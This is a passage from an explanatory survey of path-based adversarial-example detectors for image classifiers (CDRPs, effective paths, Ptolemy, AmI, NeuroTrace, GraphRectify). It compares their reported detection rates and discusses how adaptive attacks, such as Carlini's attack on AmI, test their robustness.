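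To reduce this randomness, Cao and colleagues extracted the paths one after another and added a penalty for differences from the earlier ones. The program then selects the same feature map for both images unless there is a reason not to. With the new method, the expert traced the panda error to an earlier layer. A map that detects boundaries between black and white had failed to detect the outline of the ear. The added noise had also created something like an eye in the corner of the picture, which helped complete the monkey's face.

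Nobody knows the true path of an image, so the researchers measured how often the extracted paths showed the pattern that Wang and colleagues had described. Using ResNet-101, they compared each misclassified adversarial image with its original and with ordinary images of the class it was mistaken for. A path counted as showing the pattern if it moved steadily away from the original and towards the new class through all of the last eight layers.

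For 100 ImageNet classes, about 1 per cent of the adversarial images showed the full pattern with distillation guided routing (a score of 0.011) and about 4 per cent with the new method (0.042), counting only the most similar image of the new class for each adversarial image. A single layer that goes against the trend is enough to fail the test, so paths can diverge overall without passing. The new method also has an advantage because its penalty favours paths that resemble each other. Even so, the low scores show that the smooth change from one class to another in the published examples is not typical of individual images.

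### Later forms of the idea

Wang and several of the same colleagues continued this work. In *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, Wang, Hu and Su (2019) extracted one reduced network per class instead of one per image. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2020) used both kinds and proposed two further ways to detect adversarial images.

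Another approach changes the network so that its paths are easier to separate. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) describes a network with small added modules that switch filters on or off for each image. Further training encourages different classes to use different filters. With a random forest as the detector, the AUC was 0.903 to 0.953, compared with 0.879 to 0.904 for the original paths.

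Researchers have since also used paths to change how models behave. *TraceRouter++* (2026) traces how harmful content spreads through language models and image generators. It chooses the internal features that belong to a path by combining how often they are active, how strongly they respond, and how much the output changes when they are set to zero. The last measure is close to the test Wang and colleagues used to confirm their critical channels. In adversarial tests on three image-generating models, the method raised the rate of successful defence by 8.5 to 23.1 percentage points.

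## Did later path-based detectors withstand attackers who know them?

The detector based on critical data routing paths (CDRPs) needed a 30-step search for every image, and its designers tested it only against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Later researchers made path-based detection much faster and tested it on more kinds of attack, but few tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

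### Tracing an effective path

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) borrowed an idea from software engineering, where a compiler records which sequences of instructions a program runs most often. They looked for the "effective path", the neurons and connections that supply most of the predicted class's score.

The tracing starts at the output neuron of the predicted class and works backwards. A neuron's value is a sum of products, each an input multiplied by a weight. The program ranks these products from largest to smallest and keeps the fewest that together supply at least a share θ of the total. Suppose the predicted class has a score of 10, made up of the products 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and −0.5. With θ at 0.5, the program keeps the connections that supply 4 and 3, because 4 alone is less than half of 10. It then does the same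 for the two neurons those connections come from, and continues back to the first layer.

This takes no learning, so there are no gates to adjust or penalty to choose. It also avoids Khakzar and colleagues' objection to pruned paths, because a neuron that is inactive for an image contributes a product of zero, so the program never selects it.

An effective path is a set of connections, so paths are easy to combine. The path of a class is the union of the paths of all its correctly classified training images. CDRPs have no equally simple union because each gate can take any value from 0 to 10. With θ at 0.5, the union over the whole ImageNet training set contained 20.5 per cent of AlexNet's connections and 22.2 per cent of ResNet-50's.

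Qiu and colleagues compared the class paths of LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. On average, the paths for two digits shared about half of the connections that either used. The digit 1 had the most distinctive path, sharing about 35 per cent with the others, while 5 and 8 shared 60 per cent.

### Comparing an image with its class

The detector measures how well an image's path fits the path of its predicted class. For each layer, it calculates

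overlap = connections in both paths / connections in the image's path

If an image's path has 200 connections in a layer and 180 of them belong to the class path, the overlap is 0.9. In LeNet, almost every ordinary test image had an overlap of 1, and most adversarial images had a lower overlap. In AlexNet, the overlap differed most between ordinary and adversarial images in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers meet the fully connected ones.

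The detector also traces a second path from the class with the second-highest score. For an adversarial image, this class is often the correct one, because the attack has only just pushed it out of first place. The second path therefore tends to fit its class better for an adversarial image than for an ordinary one.

The simplest version of the detector adds up the overlaps of the first path, with a weight for each layer, and subtracts a similar sum for the second path. It flags an image if the result is below a threshold. Qiu and colleagues pooled adversarial images from all the attacks, learned the weights from a tenth of them and tested the detector on the rest. The table gives its AUC.

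| Network | Attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Five untargeted attacks | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Most untargeted attacks | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Most untargeted attacks | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| AlexNet | Targeted Carlini-Wagner | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | Visible patch, half the image's size | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | Meaningless images | 0.91 |

The lowest AUC on ImageNet was 0.82, for the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD. Targeted attacks were easier to detect than untargeted ones, probably because forcing a particular wrong answer takes a larger change. The original CDRP detector's published AUCs come only from targeted attacks, so they may overstate how well it detects untargeted ones.

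Qiu and colleagues also ran a CDRP detector on the same attacks. Their simple weighted sum outperformed even a random forest trained on CDRPs, except on patches and random images. The advantage was largest for untargeted attacks. About 100 training images were enough for the weighted sum. It has only two inputs per layer, whereas a CDRP has 1,152 numbers for AlexNet and 15,104 for ResNet-50. The effective-path detector was also better at detecting attacks missing from its training data.

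The effective path was much faster to extract as well. The table gives the average time in seconds for one image.

| Network | CDRP | Full effective path | Effective path, last layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 106.4 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 406.3 | 68.3 | 0.83 |

For a deep network, tracing the whole path is still far too slow for a system that must respond immediately. Tracing only the last layers removes most of the delay, and on AlexNet, tracing more than the last three layers did not improve the AUC for nearly all attacks. The attacks in these tests came from standard software and were not adapted to the detector.

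### Faster detection with Ptolemy

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), a group that included several of the effective path's designers, wanted to detect adversarial images while the classifier was running. In *Ptolemy*, they describe a detector and additions to a computer chip that speed it up. It also compares an image's path with a class path, but gives designers three ways to save time:

- **Direction.** Backward tracing cannot start until the classifier has finished. Forward tracing keeps the largest outputs of each layer while the next layer is still running.
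- **Threshold.** The original rule has to store and sort many products. It is quicker to compare each product with a fixed number and store a single bit.
- **Layers.** The detector can skip some layers, usually the early ones.

The next table gives the running time of the classifier and detector in a simulation of the chip, as a multiple of the classifier's normal time.

| Tracing method | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
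|---|---|---|
| Backward, share of the total | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Backward, fixed threshold for half the network | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

On AlexNet, the backward methods' average AUC was up to 0.02 higher than the effective-path detector's, and the forward method's was 0.03 lower. Tracing only the last three layers cut the slowest method's running time from 12.3 to 1.1 times normal, which made it almost as fast as the others, with virtually the same AUC.

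The network in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* needs no separate tracing, because the modules that switch its filters on or off also provide the path. Skipping the unused filters made a VGG-16 network 2.44 times faster on an ordinary processor, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### An attack that imitates ordinary activations

Gan and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew both the network and the defence, which earlier work on path detectors had not done. The attacker wants an image that the classifier gets wrong but whose path looks ordinary. Paths depend on rankings and thresholds, which give no usable gradient, so the researchers tried several substitutes and kept the most effective.

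The attacker takes an image x and picks an ordinary training image x′ from another class. PGD then searches for a change δ that minimises

sum over layers of ‖activations for (x + δ) − activations for x′‖²

If all the activations match, x + δ gets the same label and the same path as x′. The attack tries five training images from different classes and keeps the closest match. It does not limit the size of δ.

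The attack fooled the AlexNet classifier every time. The mean squared change averaged 0.007. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 0.08 per value, or about five times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

The detector did worse as the attack imitated more layers. Images from the attack were easier to detect than those from ordinary attacks when it imitated only three of AlexNet's eight layers, but harder when it imitated all eight. The detector still recognised many of the images from the eight-layer attack, and Gan and colleagues concluded that it "can effectively defend against adaptive attacks".

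The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because matching every activation is much harder than matching a path. In the earlier example, the products 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and −0.5 gave a path with the first two connections. The products 4.8, 2.6, 1.6, 1 and 0 give the same path, although all five differ from the originals. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that matching the activations is sufficient but not necessary. The attacker doesn't need to match the path of any one image either, since the detector compares the path with the combined paths of many training images.

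Another reason for doubt is that the attack set no limit on δ. An attacker could therefore replace x with x′, and the detector would see an ordinary training image. This would not count as an adversarial example, but it would bring the loss to zero, so PGD must have stopped well short of the minimum for the images that the detector caught. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed the failure of an unlimited attack among their warning signs.

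A better attack could include overlap with the class path in its loss and replace each threshold with a smooth function, much as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did to defeat thermometer encoding. Gan and colleagues tried a limited exhaustive search for images with the right path, but it changed the images beyond recognition, and they left more intelligent searches to future work. Carlini and Wagner had warned in 2017 that attacking a detector with the most obvious loss function often makes it look far more robust than it is.

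Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on CDRPs or effective paths, and the only one on Ptolemy is by its designers. *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* reports no adaptive attack either, although its detector looks easier to attack. Switching filters on or off gives no gradient, but the designers trained the modules that do the switching with an approximate gradient, which an attacker could reuse.

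### A detector based on facial features

Outside researchers did examine a related detector called AmI. Tao, Ma and colleagues designed it for VGG-Face, a network that identifies people from photographs, and described it in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018). They reasoned that a correct identification depends on features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. An adversarial change leaves these features looking the same, so they inferred that the wrong answer must come from neurons that don't detect these features.

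To find the neurons tied to the nose, they replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and selected the neurons that changed by more than the median for their layer. They then copied the original nose onto other faces and selected the neurons that changed by no more than the median. They called the neurons that passed both tests "witnesses" for the nose. Ten photographs were enough to find the witnesses, and no feature had more than 19 witnesses in any layer.

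AmI runs two versions of the network. The first is the original. The second strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons that are more active than the average witness. If the two versions name different people, AmI flags the photograph. The second version multiplies the value v of each witness by

1.15 + 1 − exp(−(v − min) / (βσ))

where min is the lowest value among the witnesses in the layer and σ is their standard deviation. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. For a witness three standard deviations above the lowest, the multiplier is about 1.20 at the published setting of β = 60 and 1.60 at β = 5.

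Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack. It caught 94 per cent of the adversarial photographs on average and wrongly flagged 9.91 per cent of ordinary ones. Feature squeezing, which checks whether smoothing an image or reducing its number of colours changes the classifier's answer, caught 55 per cent and wrongly flagged 23.3 per cent.

The false-alarm rate rose from 9.91 to 27.4 per cent when the researchers left out the witnesses for the nose. They nevertheless called the method robust to the choice of witnesses, because it caught about as many adversarial images as before.

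### Carlini's attack on AmI

Carlini (2019) answered the title question of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* with a one-word abstract, "No." The paper that proposed AmI did not state a threat model, so Carlini asked its authors, who gave an l-infinity budget of 0.01, about a third of the budget in most earlier work.

Carlini chose a wrong person at random and made an adversarial image that the original network identified as that person with high confidence. The image was not designed to fool AmI. The attack succeeded if both versions of the network gave the same wrong answer. Otherwise, Carlini started again with another random choice. The attack eventually succeeded on every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate was zero.

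This result may be consistent with the 94 per cent. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about 2.7 per cent succeeded and AmI stopped the other 97 per cent or so, which is close to what Tao and colleagues reported for similar attacks. But robustness requires that no allowed change succeeds, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can keep trying in private. Carlini expected an attack aimed at AmI to need far fewer attempts.

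### The attempt to reproduce AmI

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, ran the published code and data but could not reproduce the original detection rates at β = 60. They then searched for the value of β that would match each published rate. In the table, "patch" means a printed pattern added to the photograph, and "glasses" means a patch shaped like spectacles. Each has two rows because the original study used two ways of choosing which wrong person the attack aimed for.

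| Attack | Published (%) | Reproduced at β = 60 (%) | β that matched the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97 | 19 | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98 | 40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85 | 36 | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85 | 44 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91 | 66 | 12 |
| BIM | 90 | 61 | 14 |

In practice, nobody could choose β this way, because a detector's operator doesn't know which attack is coming. Ma and Ye give no false-alarm rates for the settings in the last column.

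Ma and Ye also repeated Carlini's attack with the public code. Of the 4,264 images they report on at β = 60, only 13 fooled the original network, and AmI missed three of the 13. At β = 5, it caught those three, which they describe as a 100 per cent detection rate under Carlini's conditions.

But the new setting made AmI flag nearly everything. In the run at β = 5, which covered 6,705 images, AmI flagged all 1,320 that the original network got wrong. It also flagged 4,948 (92 per cent) of the 5,385 that the network got right, so only about a fifth of the flagged images were ones the network had got wrong. A detector that flags this many images would catch most adversarial ones even if it could not recognise them, so the retuned setting does not rebut Carlini's attack.

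AmI's results also varied with the software library and operating system. It detected two of three adversarial images with PyTorch on Windows, two of four with PyTorch on a Mac, and none of four with Caffe on Linux. These samples are tiny, but a detector's results should not depend on such details.

Tao and colleagues reported false-alarm rates on two sets of ordinary photographs, so Ma and Ye are unfair to criticise the original study for testing only adversarial images and ignoring false alarms. The more serious problem is that no reproduction has shown both the high detection rates and the low false-alarm rate.

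### Paths chosen for detection

CDRPs and effective paths are meant to explain a prediction, and their use for detection came second. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, instead searched directly for paths that separate ordinary images from unusual ones. Each of their paths has only one neuron or channel per layer. The search for one class's path works as follows:

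1. The program picks a random neuron or channel in each layer.
2. It records their activations for the ordinary training images of that class and fits a boundary around them.
3. It applies the boundary to a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, with the threshold set so that 95 per cent of the ordinary ones pass, and counts how many adversarial ones it catches.
4. It replaces one neuron at random, repeats the second and third steps, and keeps the replacement if the new path catches more.

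The search tries 5,000 replacements, which took about five and a half hours for a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10. The detector combines 21 paths for each class by a vote. The search runs in advance, so checking a new image requires only the activations on the stored paths. In the same study, extracting an effective path from that network took 24 seconds per image.

The researchers tested the detector against FGSM, PGD, JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, on five networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Street View House Numbers. They do not give the attack budgets. The AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all 25 combinations of attack and network. Compared with several earlier methods, the detector caught the most adversarial images in 11 combinations and the second most in eight.

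The table gives the percentage of adversarial images caught for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-44 at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and shows how that percentage depends on the attacks used to choose the paths.

| Attack | Effective path | New paths, chosen with FGSM only | New paths, chosen with all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 29.1 | 93.4 | 99.5 |
| JSMA | 79.9 | 88.8 | 94.2 |
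| DeepFool | 40.6 | 30.6 | 84.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 38.6 | 30.9 | 85.0 |

Paths chosen with FGSM alone worked well against PGD but missed more than two thirds of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. The retrained detectors of 2017 had the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues also used ordinary images from the test set to choose paths and set thresholds, which may have inflated the results.

Zhao and colleagues report lower figures for the effective path than the original study would suggest. On this network, its AUC against FGSM was only 0.73. They used different networks and a different program to extract the paths, so the results are not directly comparable. For meaningless images designed to receive a confident label, the AUC was between 0.42 and 0.54 on the five networks, no better than guessing. They explain that when a network is as confident about an unusual image as about an ordinary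 one, the effective paths look alike.

This suggests a simple strategy against effective paths, which is to keep changing an image after the label flips until the network assigns very high confidence to the wrong label. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for this. Zhao and colleagues did not try it, or any attack designed to evade their detector. Their detector should be easier to attack than one that uses rankings and thresholds, because its boundaries are smooth functions of the activations. An attacker could add the score from each path to the loss and follow the gradient.

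### Graphs of the whole computation

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses much more of the network's activity than a single path. It turns each classification into a graph. The nodes are the channels or neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold, and the connections between them carry the network's weights. A second neural network, built to process graphs, decides whether the input was ordinary or adversarial. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-20, each graph had about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 connections.

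The researchers used six attacks on CIFAR-10. FGSM, PGD and a self-adjusting form of PGD from AutoAttack need the classifier's gradients, while Square Attack, SPSA and an attack that transforms parts of the image do not. When they trained and tested a detector on the same attack, the AUC was at least 0.994. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector caught 89 to 99 per cent of adversarial images. These figures are imprecise because that rate amounts to only two false alarms among the 200 ordinary test images.

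A detector trained on all six attacks classified at least 99.75 per cent of the test graphs correctly. In a harder test, detectors trained on the gradient-based attacks and tested on the others, or the reverse, were still 96.7 to 100 per cent accurate. This range is consistent with a test set of only 30 ordinary and 30 adversarial images, in which each error would change the accuracy by 1.7 points.

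The perturbation budget is a bigger concern. It went up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and people would easily notice such changes in a photograph. Ben Hmida and colleagues chose a large budget as a stress test for the detector, but larger changes are usually easier to detect. Several earlier detectors recognised large changes and missed small ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector performs at 8/255.

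NeuroTrace also scored higher than CIGA, a 2024 detector that builds graphs from the neurons most relevant to a prediction. On PGD images, NeuroTrace had a detection rate of 99.75 per cent, compared with 90.09 per cent for CIGA. But NeuroTrace was trained on adversarial images, while CIGA was trained only on ordinary ones.

Ben Hmida and colleagues measured 16 to 21 seconds to extract a graph from the CIFAR-10 classifier, but elsewhere in the paper they estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds when processing images in batches. They recommend the method mainly for examining inputs after the event. They say they did not test an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector, and call such a test a crucial next step.

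### A recent test with informed attackers

*Learning to Verify* (2026) observes that most detectors still depend on a score learned or calculated from the classifier's internal response. An attacker with access to the detector can try to lower that score while keeping the image misclassified, so the lack of adaptive tests is a problem for other detectors as well as path-based ones.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) does consider attackers who know the detector. It also addresses a problem with all detectors that use internal activations: they become useless when the classifier is replaced, because the new network represents images differently. Its detector summarises several stages of the classifier as nodes in a small graph and links stages with similar activations. When the classifier changes, the method freezes the part of the detector that reads the graph and trains only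 the part that converts the new network's activations into nodes.

The experiments covered transfers of a detector between two sizes of ResNet and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a smaller kind of network, on three image collections. Four attacks targeted the classifier and the detector together. Across all the tests, the transferred detector had a higher AUC than one trained from scratch on the new classifier.

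This test is more demanding than those in the other recent studies, but it compares two detectors under the same attacks, and one can beat the other without either being robust. The advantage also depended on the amount of training data. With very few labelled images for the new classifier, a detector trained from scratch could do about as well.
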